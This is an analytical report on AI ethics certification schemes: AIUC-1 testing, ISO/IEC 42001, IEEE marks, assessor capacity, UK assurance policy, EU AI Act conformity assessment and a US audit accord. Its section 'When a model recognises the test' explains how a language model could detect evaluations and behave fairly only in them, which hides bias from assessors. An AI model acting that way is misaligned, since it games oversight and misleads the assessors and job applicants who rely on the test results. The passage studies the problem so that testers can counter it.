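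Repeated testing helps most if the agent stays the same. CFO Dive reports that KPMG's certified agent, aIQ Capture, went through more than 900 technical tests without revealing a critical or major vulnerability. If an agent makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 cases, even 900 tests that resemble real use will miss the error about 41% of the time (0.999⁹⁰⁰). Four such rounds on the same agent, or 3,600 tests, will miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the company replaces the model every quarter, each round has a 41% chance of missing an equally rare error in the new model.

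Between tests, AIUC-1 relies on the company's own controls. The company must decide which changes need approval and appoint someone to approve each type. The standard's examples include choosing a different model, altering its main instructions, adding or removing safeguards, and any other change that moves test performance by 10% or more. That threshold can miss a large drop in accuracy for one group. If people over 60 make up a tenth of applicants and accuracy for them falls by 20 percentage points, overall accuracy falls by only two points.

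According to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page by Fin, which sells customer service agents, a certificate is valid for 12 months and tests are needed every three months to keep it. The AIUC-1 requirements do not oblige certificate holders to tell AIUC about a change, and they include no terms for suspending or withdrawing a certificate. AIUC has separate guidance on recertification, so a buyer should ask which rules apply if an agent fails a quarterly test.

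Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and find out which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the seller has considerable freedom to decide what counts as part of the agent.

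Zeltser is more worried about AIUC's combination of roles. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, whose income came from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hit their own insurance business. This gives them a good reason to care about an agent that makes unauthorised payments, but less reason to care about one that unfairly rejects job applicants, because most of those applicants will never find out and make a claim.

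### The joint offering with American accountants

In October 2026 the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) and AIUC announced a joint certification that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). SOC 2 is the AICPA's framework for examining an organisation's controls over its information systems, and many business customers already ask software suppliers for a SOC 2 report. AIUC-1 complements SOC 2 reasonably well, since SOC 2 does not cover risks specific to AI agents.

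Bramwell reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. Buyers should take "business risk" literally, because a review of that kind may protect an employer from data leaks and lawsuits without showing that the employer's software treats applicants fairly.

The offering is still in a pilot phase, and the AICPA's magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, reports that a full launch is expected in early 2027. The AICPA has also proposed changes to the SOC 2 criteria and is accepting comments until mid-January, and AIUC updates AIUC-1 regularly. Two companies could therefore hold certificates with the same name but have met different criteria, so a certificate should identify the versions of both the standard and the system.

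### A hiring tool gets a new language model

Suppose a software company sells a tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to interview. The tool earns an AIUC-1 certificate on 10 January and passes its next outside test on 10 April. On 10 May the company replaces the tool's language model with a cheaper one from another developer. An employer that screens 3,000 applicants a month will have used the new model on about 6,000 people before the next test is due on 10 July.

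The certificate still has eight months to run, but much of the evidence behind it describes the old model:

| Evidence | After the replacement | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights, encryption and plans for failures | Holds if the company left them alone | The company confirms this |
| Limits on the tool's actions that ordinary software enforces | Holds | The company checks that the new model uses the same connections |
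| Limits that depend on the model following instructions | Lapses | The company tests them before release, and AIUC tests them again |
| Outside tests for attacks, harmful outputs and invented answers | Lapses | AIUC repeats them |
| The model developer's tests for misuse, and its copyright protections | Lapses | The company gets new evidence from the new developer |
| Where applicants' data goes and who keeps it | Uncertain | The company examines the new developer's terms |
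| Selection rates for men and women | Lapses | The company and the employer calculate them again |
| The company's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, if it has one | Continues | Its certification body can examine how the company handled the change |

An assessor has to know how a control works, as the limits on the tool's actions show. If the tool's login does not allow it to delete an application, it cannot do so whichever language model it uses. But if the only safeguard is an instruction to the model not to delete anything, the new model may follow that instruction less reliably than the old one.

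Under AIUC-1, the company must run its own tests on the new model, have the responsible person approve the change, and check how the new developer handles data, security and compliance. A conscientious company would also arrange an early outside test and tell its customers, but the requirements oblige it to do neither. An employer's contract should therefore require the company to give notice and allow the employer to stay on the old model until it has seen new results.

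The employer also needs to compare the rates at which the model recommends men and women. Suppose that out of 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the old model recommended 300 men and 270 women, a ratio of 0.90. The new one recommends 335 men and 235 women. Both models recommend 570 people, so recruiters notice no difference in their workload, and the shortlists may look equally good. But the ratio has fallen to 0.70, well below the American four-fifths rule of thumb. The gap between the two rates is now about five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The old bias audit is still correct about the old model, but the employer no longer uses that model.

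The model may also change without the company deciding to change it. If the developer updates it under the same name, the company's approval procedure won't be triggered. The company might first notice different results on its fixed set of test cases, if it keeps one. Otherwise it won't notice the new model until the July test, and perhaps not even then if the results still look acceptable.

### When a model recognises the test

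All of this assumes that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. A language model may detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than usual. For example, a fairness test for hiring software might consist of 50 pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's name. Real applications don't come in such pairs, so a capable model could infer the purpose of the test.

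Suppose the model treats applicants unfairly in a share *p* of ordinary cases, but detects a share *r* of the test cases and treats applicants fairly in all of those. The test will then find unfair treatment in only (1 − *r*)*p* of its cases. If *p* is 10% and *r* is 80%, the measured rate is 2% instead of 10%. Running more tests of the same kind will only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong figure.

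A harmful replacement could also look like an improvement if the new model can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose the old hiring model never recognised a test and treated 6% of applicants unfairly, both in tests and in use. The new model treats 10% unfairly in use but only 2% in tests. An assessor who compared only the test results would conclude that the new model was fairer.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers might check it for signs that the model has detected the test. A remark such as "this looks like a test" is a useful warning, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model hasn't detected the test. AIUC cautions in its 2026 submission that a model's displayed reasoning may not reflect the steps it took, and that relying on it can give false assurance. AIUC prefers records of what an agent did, including the information it retrieved,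 the tools it used and the results. These records can show that an agent behaved well in a test, but not whether it would have behaved the same way outside one.

AIUC-1 calls for restricted access to the details of attack tests, which makes those details less likely to end up in a future model's training data. But it does not require testers to check whether a model recognises a test. Quarterly testing only partly solves this problem, since a model that recognises the January test may also recognise the April one, especially if the testers reuse their format.

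Tests done only before release are the most vulnerable, because assessors have no ordinary behaviour to compare them with. Once a hiring tool is in use, an assessor can compare its test results with its recommendations on real applications. If it seems fair in tests but recommends women far less often than equally qualified men in practice, the assessor should distrust the tests. The assessor can also mix invented applications in with real ones, matching their format and time of day, and remove them before recruiters choose whom to interview. Both methods need the employer's cooperation and access to applicants' personal data, so a scheme that uses them should make that access a condition of the certificate from the start.

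## Why it is hard to extend a scheme to many systems

Every retest and surveillance audit uses hours that an assessor could have spent on a new system. As a rough illustration, if 300 assessors each give a scheme 400 hours a year, they have 120,000 hours in total. At 200 hours per assessment, they can complete 600 assessments a year. If certificates last three years, the scheme is limited to 1,800 certified systems at once.

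Two surveillance audits of 50 hours each raise the work per certificate from 200 hours to 300, and the total falls to 1,200. The general formula is:

systems certified at once = *A* × *H* × *T* / (*I* + *S*)

*A* is the number of assessors, *H* the hours each gives per year, *T* the life of a certificate in years, *I* the hours the assessment takes, and *S* the total hours for surveillance audits during that life. A renewal counts as a new assessment.

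Even 1,200 systems is few compared with the number of companies that use AI. According to EVS's *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page by Estonia's standards body, 20% of enterprises in the European Union used AI in 2025. At that rate, a country with 100,000 enterprises would have 20,000 that use AI, and the scheme could certify one system each for 6% of them. Many of their systems are spam filters and similar tools that don't need certification, but many companies also use more than one system.

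### What published figures do to the estimate

Schemes publish few of the numbers needed for the formula. IEEE's older list of assessors has about 300 names, and the registry for its updated professional certification has about 240. The registry lists only 19 of those 240 people as having a further qualification, such as lead assessor or licensed assessor. It may be incomplete, because IEEE is still moving people over from the older programme.

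For hours, the best published figure is the 2,000 person-hours that AstraZeneca's audit took. That audit covered a whole company's governance, so it is an imperfect substitute for the assessment of one system, though it also involved no technical tests of models. The estimate changes a great deal with these inputs, even if everything else stays the same:

| Assessors | Hours per assessment | Systems certified at once |
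|---|---|---|
| 300 | 200 | 1,200 |
| 300 | 2,000 | 171 |
| 19 | 200 | 76 |
| 19 | 2,000 | 11 |

A shorter certificate life also reduces the number of systems a scheme can cover. If certificates lasted 12 months, as under AIUC-1, 300 assessors could keep only 600 systems certified, even without surveillance audits.

Companies more often publish how long certification took from start to finish. An AIUC-1 assessment typically takes four to eight weeks, and Digicust's took about a year. SGS's *Brookcourt Solutions Ensures Ethical AI with ISO/IEC 42001* (2025) reports nine months for a British security company, including the time it spent interpreting the standard and building its management system. These figures don't measure the assessors' working hours, since an assessor may spend weeks waiting for a client's documents.

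IEEE charges 2,999 dollars to upgrade a product it has already listed to full certification. At a hypothetical rate of 150 dollars an hour, that would cover about 20 hours of an assessor's time. Either the client pays the assessor separately or the work takes much less than 200 hours, but IEEE's price list does not show which.

### Obstacles that more assessors would not remove

A scheme with enough money could train several hundred more people. IEEE asks candidates for its professional certification to have one year of work experience with AI, take a course and pass an exam. But a larger workforce would still face several problems.

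One difficulty in extending a scheme is that its criteria need adapting to each use. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that general standards can require a developer to measure robustness or keep logs but cannot set thresholds that make sense in every sector. A miss rate that is acceptable for a tool that detects bad posts, for example, can be unacceptable for one that detects tumours. They propose general standards for methods and evidence, with thresholds set in a separate profile for each sector. A profile for clinical software, for instance, might set the minimum share of sick patients that the software must detect and require its confidence scores to be accurate for every demographic group.

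The work of writing a profile is spread across the products that use it. If a profile takes 2,000 hours to write, that is five hours per product when 400 products use it, but 500 hours per product when only four do, which is more than the assessment itself takes. Schemes will therefore probably grow most easily in markets with many similar products, such as recruitment software, and slowly for unusual systems, some of which may most need careful assessment.

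Companies also have to know which AI systems they have before they can submit them for assessment. ATB and AstraZeneca both struggled to list theirs, and adding assessors would not solve this problem.

Suppliers may also withhold information that assessors need. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), lists access to information as one of four barriers. Depending on the service, an assessor may need the training data, the model's parameters, records of changes or governance documents. DSIT reports that companies hold these back because they fear losing trade secrets, put commercial work first or don't realise how risky their systems are. Some also worry that sharing too much could create a security problem. If a bank's supplier refuses, the bank can do little except negotiate, as ATB found.

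One technical remedy is a secure enclave, a protected computing environment in which an outsider can run tests without taking away the model or the data. The UK's AI Security Institute, the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted one. An enclave could help protect trade secrets, but the supplier has to agree to set it up, and it doesn't help if the supplier never kept the records.

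Small firms are also at a disadvantage because much of the cost does not shrink with the company. At 150 dollars an hour, 300 hours of assessment and surveillance cost 45,000 dollars over three years, or 15,000 a year. That is 3% of sales for a product that brings in 500,000 dollars a year, and 0.03% for one that brings in 50 million. These figures exclude the applicant's own work. Brookcourt, the security company that SGS certified, had help from a consulting firm in its own corporate group, whereas a start-up would have to hire outside consultants. DSIT points to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

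### Getting many assessors to agree

Five assessors can settle hard cases by discussing them together, but in a scheme with 300, the same evidence may pass in one country and fail in another. Small differences add up when a system has to meet every criterion. If two assessors have a 98% chance of agreeing on any one criterion, and their disagreements are independent, they will agree on all 43 criteria in the Vienna pilot only 42% of the time (0.98⁴³). At 95% per criterion, the figure is 11%. A single disagreement could change the final decision for a system near the pass mark, though not every disagreement would.

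Growth also gives applicants more assessors to choose from. If each assessor would independently pass a certain inadequate system with probability *q*, a company willing to try *k* of them succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ. If *q* is 20%, being willing to try three assessors raises the chance of success from 20% to 49%, even though the scheme's average strictness has not changed. A scheme owner could prevent this by recording abandoned applications and showing them to the next assessor, although some honest applicants would dislike having a record of their first attempt.

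When two assessors have judged the same file, a scheme owner can measure their consistency with Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If assessors agree on 85% of requirements when chance alone would produce 82% agreement, kappa is only (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17. No AI ethics scheme described so far has published a kappa value.

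A scheme can measure how consistent its assessors are without losing much capacity. If a second assessor repeated one in ten of the initial assessments, the illustrative scheme could keep 1,125 systems certified instead of 1,200. The results would also show which criteria cause the most disagreement, so the scheme owner could rewrite those first. UKAS says its work includes skills frameworks for AI assessors. Common training should help, but assessors who take the same course can still interpret a vague criterion differently.

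Technical tests need a different kind of agreement. Many AI systems give slightly different results on each run, so two laboratories that follow the same instructions may measure accuracies of 68% and 71%. Bisconti and Galisai suggest defining reproducibility as the stability of a measured property under controlled variation, rather than requiring identical outputs. A standard would specify how much variation is acceptable, laboratories would report the spread across runs and hardware, and developers would supply a ready-made test environment. If the standard allowed a difference of four percentage points, the two laboratories' results would count as agreeing, but so would results that differed because of a real decline of three points.

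### Ways to spend fewer hours on each system

Four remedies reduce the work per assessment. The table applies an illustrative saving from each to the same 120,000 hours, leaving out surveillance audits.

| Remedy | Assumption | Assessments a year | What the scheme gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 hours each | 600 | |
| Risk tiers | 80% of systems need only 40 hours | 1,667 | A thorough check of systems rated too low |
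| Automated tests | 40 hours of testing fall to 4 | 732 | Attention to faults that the tests do not measure |
| Evidence templates | Reading and checking take 20 hours less | 667 | Some chance of noticing risks that have no place in the template |
| Reuse of evidence | 50 products share a model that takes 60 hours to assess, and each needs 10 hours to check the fit | 794 | Independent checks of the same component |

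Risk tiers save the most work because they remove most of the assessment for most systems. They are already common. The Vienna classifier, for example, was exempt from some of the accountability criteria because it was rated low-risk. In the example, 1,333 of the 1,667 systems would get the light assessment. If 5% of those should have been rated high-risk, the scheme would certify up to 67 high-risk systems a year after doing a fifth of the proper work. It seems well worth having a second assessor re-rate a random tenth of the low-risk systems, which at eight hours each would take less than 1% of the scheme's total hours.

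Automation has a limited effect in this calculation because it speeds up only the tests. Even if they took no time, the remaining 160 hours per assessment would cap the scheme at 750 assessments a year. CertX's automated retesting is more useful for catching changes between assessments than for increasing the number of first certificates.

Automated tools can also repeat a bad measurement thousands of times. According to a World Privacy Forum report cited by DSIT, as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm. A poor fairness metric in a popular tool could skew the assessment of every system in the scheme, while a human assessor using the same metric would misjudge only a few systems a year.

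Templates help assessors find information. In the portfolio that Bisconti and Galisai describe, a test report or process record supports every claim, an index and a cross-reference table link the evidence to the legal requirements, and a log lists changes since release. They argue that this reduces assessment time and makes assessors more consistent, which is plausible, but they give no measurements. The 20 hours in the table are a guess. Applicants also learn from templates what a passing file looks like. After a few years, an assessor may see the same well-phrased paragraph on human oversight in 50 files and have to work out which companies' staff actually work that way.

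Reusing assessment evidence could matter more as companies build more products on the same few models. In *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure*, a paper for the British technology trade association techUK, Buckley (2026) points out that most organisations running essential services buy AI instead of building it, and that reusable evidence could cut costs for both buyers and suppliers. With reuse, a supplier whose model is in 50 products would also deal with one assessor instead of 50, which might make it more willing to share information.

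In the example, assessing the shared model once reduces the work on the 50 products from 10,000 hours to 7,560. Each product still needs its ten-hour check of the fit, because the risk depends on how the product is used. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts equipment failures, where much depends on how operators read its warnings and how false alarms affect their trust. If the shared model's only assessor missed a fault, all 50 certificates would be wrong, whereas 50 separate assessors would probably not all have missed it.

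### IEEE's lighter mark

IEEE also licenses individuals to carry out a simpler review. Candidates pass the professional certification course and then a master-level assessor course, and apply for a licence that lets them use the "Assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd" logo. Licensed assessors can review a company's system and submit the result to IEEE's product registry. A licence costs $999 a year, though assessors who already held the credential in February 2026 could get the first year free.

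IEEE calls this a "basic review" and a bridge between an unaudited product and a certified one. IEEE gives no typical number of hours, but if a review took 20 hours, the illustrative workforce could do 6,000 a year, ten times as many as full assessments. Smaller companies could afford a basic review, and a company that found gaps could fix them before paying for certification. The 499-dollar listing fee would be deducted from the price of the upgrade.

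The most important thing missing from IEEE's list of steps is a second reviewer. The assessor performs the review and submits it to the registry, with no separate certifier in between. The same person may find the client, agree the price, do the work and decide whether to submit it. An assessor with an annual licence fee to cover has some reason to keep clients happy. If the review goes badly, the company may never appear in the registry.

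IEEE offers a mark that is based on a basic review of one product and falls short of certification. IEEE advertises the mark as proof of a company's dedication to ethical AI, which such a review cannot establish. The mark would be more useful if each registry entry showed what the assessor examined, which criteria applied and how long the review took. Buyers could then use it as a first screening and ask for certification where the risks are higher.

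### Certifying the organisation under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids the need to assess each system because the certificate covers the organisation's procedures. An auditor can examine those procedures in one audit whether the company has three AI systems or 300.

Other management standards show how far this approach can grow. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) counts 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality management and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security, the latter covering 179,877 sites. The summary lists 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, which was then about a year old. Certification bodies and their clients announce individual certificates, but there is no reliable worldwide total yet. Claims about how quickly ISO/IEC 42001 is spreading therefore rest on these announcements, which leave out companies that failed or let a certificate lapse.

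Certification announcements show how varied the holders are. SGS's *Certifying the First Legislative Body Worldwide Against ISO/IEC 42001* (2026) concerns Bahrain's Council of Representatives, while AWS, Amazon's cloud business, holds a certificate that covers four AI services. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings. One of the four services, Amazon Bedrock, lets customers build their own products on models from several developers. The certificate does not cover a hiring tool that a customer builds there, because the auditor examined how AWS manages the service, not the tool.

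A certificate that covers an organisation's procedures cannot show that its own AI systems are fair. If a company has 300 AI systems and six treat people unfairly, an auditor who picks ten at random to check whether staff followed the procedures has an 81% chance of missing all six. An auditor who does pick one of the six may still find nothing wrong if the company followed its procedures but chose a poor measure of fairness.

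SGS's headline that Brookcourt "Ensures Ethical AI" is too strong, because the article describes an accredited audit of a management system and mentions no test of any AI system. The disclaimer that ISO/IEC 42006 requires on such certificates does little to correct this, since publicity about a certificate usually reaches more people than the certificate does.

A sensible compromise would be to certify the organisation first and then assess only its riskiest systems individually. The management audit should already have produced a list of systems, their risk ratings and the names of people to interview, so each system assessment could need less preparation. The scheme would still rely on the company's own ratings to select systems, so an assessor should also examine a few rated low-risk.

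### Schemes that do not recognise one another

A company that sells in several markets may need more than one certificate. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report for a Canadian AI centre, finds that firms are unsure which frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. It cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI-related standards. The British government's market study *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) also lists differing frameworks and terminology as obstacles.

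An international arrangement between accreditation bodies already provides most of what is needed for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates to be recognised in other countries. The German certifier DQS, for example, relies on American accreditation and describes its certificates as internationally recognised. CertBetter, a trade website, reports that the organisation in charge of this arrangement since January 2026 also covers laboratories, which may help AI schemes that need both an audit and a laboratory test.

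In practice, one accreditation may not satisfy every customer. BSI added Dutch and American accreditation to its British one, which would have gained it little if recognition across countries worked perfectly. BSI says the additions help it support clients in particular markets, so some buyers presumably still prefer an accreditation body they know.

Private ethics schemes have no comparable arrangement. Accepting one another's certificates would also be harder for them because their criteria differ. IEEE and CertX, for example, have different criteria for transparency. Seven schemes would need 21 separate agreements for every pair to recognise each other's certificates, but only seven comparisons if each scheme compared its criteria with a common list.

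Full recognition could also start the race to the bottom that the CDEI fears, with applicants choosing whichever scheme required the least. Recognising individual pieces of evidence saves less but is safer, because no scheme has to lower its requirements. For example, an ISO/IEC 42001 audit that confirmed who is responsible for a system could count towards IEEE's accountability criteria, while the applicant would still have to produce new evidence about bias.

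### Britain's attempt to build a market

The British government has the most detailed public plan for removing these obstacles. According to DSIT's September 2025 roadmap, Britain's AI assurance market has more than 524 companies employing about 12,500 people, but third-party assessors make up only a small part of it. The roadmap lists four barriers: uncertain quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information and too little innovation. On quality, DSIT found that certifications of competence in AI assurance existed but no UKAS-accredited organisation issued them.

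DSIT considered three ways to raise quality:

- **Certify or register people** who have the right skills. DSIT preferred this in the near term, though it thought a regulated profession premature.
- **Certify assurance processes**, such as a firm's method for auditing bias. DSIT worried that this would be slow and expensive for small firms, and would imply a consensus on good practice that does not exist.
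- **Accredit assurance firms.** Their services vary so much that DSIT thought it would be hard to write general requirements for them.

The roadmap did not cover certification of AI products, though DSIT says its approach would complement such a regime if one emerged. The plan could therefore give Britain better assessors without producing any certified systems, although a product scheme would need those assessors anyway. Research by DSIT and the Alan Turing Institute found that auditors have to judge wider effects on society as well as technical compliance, and that firms mostly train them in-house because practical courses are scarce or expensive.

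| Barrier | Measure in the roadmap | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | A consortium to develop the profession | Launched in June; voluntary code of ethics in preparation |
| Skills | A skills and competencies framework | In preparation |
| Access to information | A map of what assessors need, leading to guidelines | In preparation |
| Innovation | An £11 million fund for new assurance methods | Measurement centre launched; applications to the fund only just opening in September |

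The consortium is led by BCS, the professional institute for IT, and has an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* names its members, who include UKAS, BSI and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists the first year's tasks. Besides the code and the skills framework, the consortium is to specify what information different kinds of assessment require and recommend how British professional standards could fit those of other countries. The information requirements may help most with scale, because a buyer could copy them into a contract before a supplier has any reason to refuse.

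The largest sum so far has gone to measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), a contract notice, records a direct award of £10.5 million to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) for four years from April 2026. The centre is to develop testing tools and help companies validate their own. NPL calls the centre a cornerstone of the innovation fund, and *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement* (Horton, 2026) describes it similarly. It is unclear from these sources whether the £10.5 million comes out of the fund's £11 million. If it does, only about £500,000 remains for everyone else. Under the roadmap, the first round of applications was due in spring 2026, but techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for a meeting in late September, still discussed what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

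techUK also noted then that the sector had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards. A year is a short time to create either. The government's growth forecasts are harder to take seriously. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* estimated in November 2024 that the British market could exceed £6.53 billion by 2035, and ten months later DSIT's roadmap put the potential at more than £18.8 billion for the same year. Both figures assume that the barriers come down, and weak demand may hold the market back even if they do.

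In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (November 2026), Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose giving the AI Security Institute a larger role. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use its free testing software, Inspect. They argue that a common tool would lower costs for new assessment firms and let people trained on it move between employers. It should also make test results easier to compare, though a weakness in the tool would affect every firm that used it. Under the proposal, the institute would help set requirements for firms that assess AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify those that met them. Limiting the requirements to critical infrastructure avoids part of DSIT's objection that assurance firms are too varied to judge by one standard. But the institute's remit is currently security research, so ministers would have to widen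 it, and assessing fairness would need expertise from elsewhere.

In a paper published two weeks later, Buckley asks the government to map where AI is used in critical infrastructure and who is responsible for it. Without that map, nobody can say how many systems those firms would have to assess.

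## What law and buyers ask for, and whether certificates influence them

A supplier has more reason to pay for a certificate if a law accepts it as proof or if customers won't buy without it. The EU AI Act gives legal weight to some outside assessments, but not to the voluntary ethics certificates described so far.

### Who assesses a high-risk system in Europe

Most of the AI Act's requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's official summary, *AI Act*, these include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

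The assessment does not always involve an outsider. Article 43 of the Act sets out different routes:

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | Software that reads emotions from faces |
| Other listed uses | The provider | Software for recruitment, credit scoring or marking exams |
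| AI in products already covered by EU safety law | Whoever that law requires, usually an outside body | Software that diagnoses skin lesions |

A notified body is an assessment organisation that a national authority has designated for this work. Authorisation from IEEE or another private scheme owner does not make an assessor a notified body.

Hiring software, in the middle row, is one of the most common examples in debates about AI ethics, yet its provider may assess it without outside help. The provider then adds the CE marking, which the Act defines as a marking by which the provider itself indicates conformity (definition reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A hiring tool can therefore carry the marking without any outside test, though an employer who sees it may assume that a laboratory tested the tool. New York asks for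 much less evidence about such software but requires an independent auditor.

Autischer and colleagues improved and assessed their own emotion recognition model. Under the Act, a company selling a similar model could assess it internally only if there were harmonised standards for it to apply. The Viennese email sorter would probably not count as high-risk, so the Act would not require a conformity assessment, and a voluntary certificate could be the only outside check.

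The Act is stricter than most private schemes about later changes. A change counts as a "substantial modification" if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The provider must then assess the system again. A company that replaced the language model in its hiring tool would have to check whether the tool still met the requirements, and might need a new assessment if it had not planned for the replacement.

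### What harmonised standards do

The Act's requirements are broad. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, are meant to supply the detail. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the requirements that standard covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it is adequate.

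ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this presumption because, as Autischer and colleagues point out, it is not a technical specification for individual systems. The Fraunhofer catalogue is for assessing individual systems, but it predates the final Act, so it cannot prove compliance either.

An ethics mark has the same limitation, because a private scheme owner chose the criteria. The evidence behind it may still be useful. Wiener Stadtwerke's file on accountability, for example, could help document human oversight, but it would not establish that a system is secure against attack. A buyer of a high-risk system should therefore ask for the provider's EU declaration of conformity, which the Act requires, and treat any ethics certificate as additional evidence.

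### New dates and missing standards

The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems:

| Systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU safety law | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The change came in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its preamble attributes the change to late standards and delays in setting up national conformity assessment systems, which made compliance more burdensome than expected.

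According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard appeared in October 2026, and the others are still in development. The published standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, so it does not specify how accurate a hiring tool should be. A provider that wants the legal presumption should check that the Official Journal lists the standard.

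Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Omnibus more cosmetic than real and says it mainly gives Brussels more time. Raposo complains that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also object to the delay, because applicants rejected by hiring software must wait another 16 months for the Act's protection.

During the delay, certification bodies can offer companies the reassurance about AI that they want and cannot yet get from the official system. But a three-year certificate issued in December 2026 will remain valid until December 2029, two years after the rules for recruitment begin to apply. By then, its criteria may differ from the harmonised standards, so buyers will need to ask which requirements the assessor used.

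The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. The European Union has amended it to extend this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, which could help assessors who test for bias. These organisations may process such data only in exceptional cases, where strictly necessary and with safeguards. The change eases the conflict between privacy and fairness testing, though an employer still has to persuade applicants to supply the information.

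### The White House accord

The United States has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that develop the most advanced models:

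1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor.

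The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will keep a self-regulatory framework for major developers. Basu (2026) sums up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accept that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

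The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
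| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee |

The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards for the controls they are supposed to assess. This could be useful if a company lets its auditor criticise a draft, but an auditor who helps to write the standards will later have to judge the company against them. Audits have no completion deadline, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and receiving the first report a year later.

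The standards due in January are also internal. If an auditor's job is to check whether the company follows its standard, even a strict auditor can do little about a weak one. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set common standards, which would at least make audits easier to compare.

Desai, who criticised the accord for leaving independence undefined, also says these audits need two kinds of expertise. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence. Neither background qualifies someone to assess every aspect of an AI system.

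### Ethical harm and catastrophic risk

News reports use the word "audit" for both the accord's assessments and New York's bias calculations, but the two have little in common. The dangers Mascellino lists from the accord are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. Ethics schemes mostly deal with less dramatic harm to people applying for jobs, loans or public services.

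| | Ethics certification | Outside audit under the accord |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A system in a stated use, or an organisation's procedures | A developer's controls over its most advanced models |
| Typical question | Does this hiring tool treat women fairly? | Would the developer notice if its model could help someone make a chemical weapon? |
| People at risk | Those whom the system judges or serves | Potentially anyone |
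| Who gets the result | The applicant, and buyers who see the certificate | A committee of the developer's board |

A model could come through the accord's audit without criticism and then, as part of a hiring tool, rank men above equally qualified women. Conversely, a bank's lending assistant could be fair, and certified by a careful assessor, yet run on a model capable of planning a cyberattack. Neither assessment would be wrong, because they cover different things.

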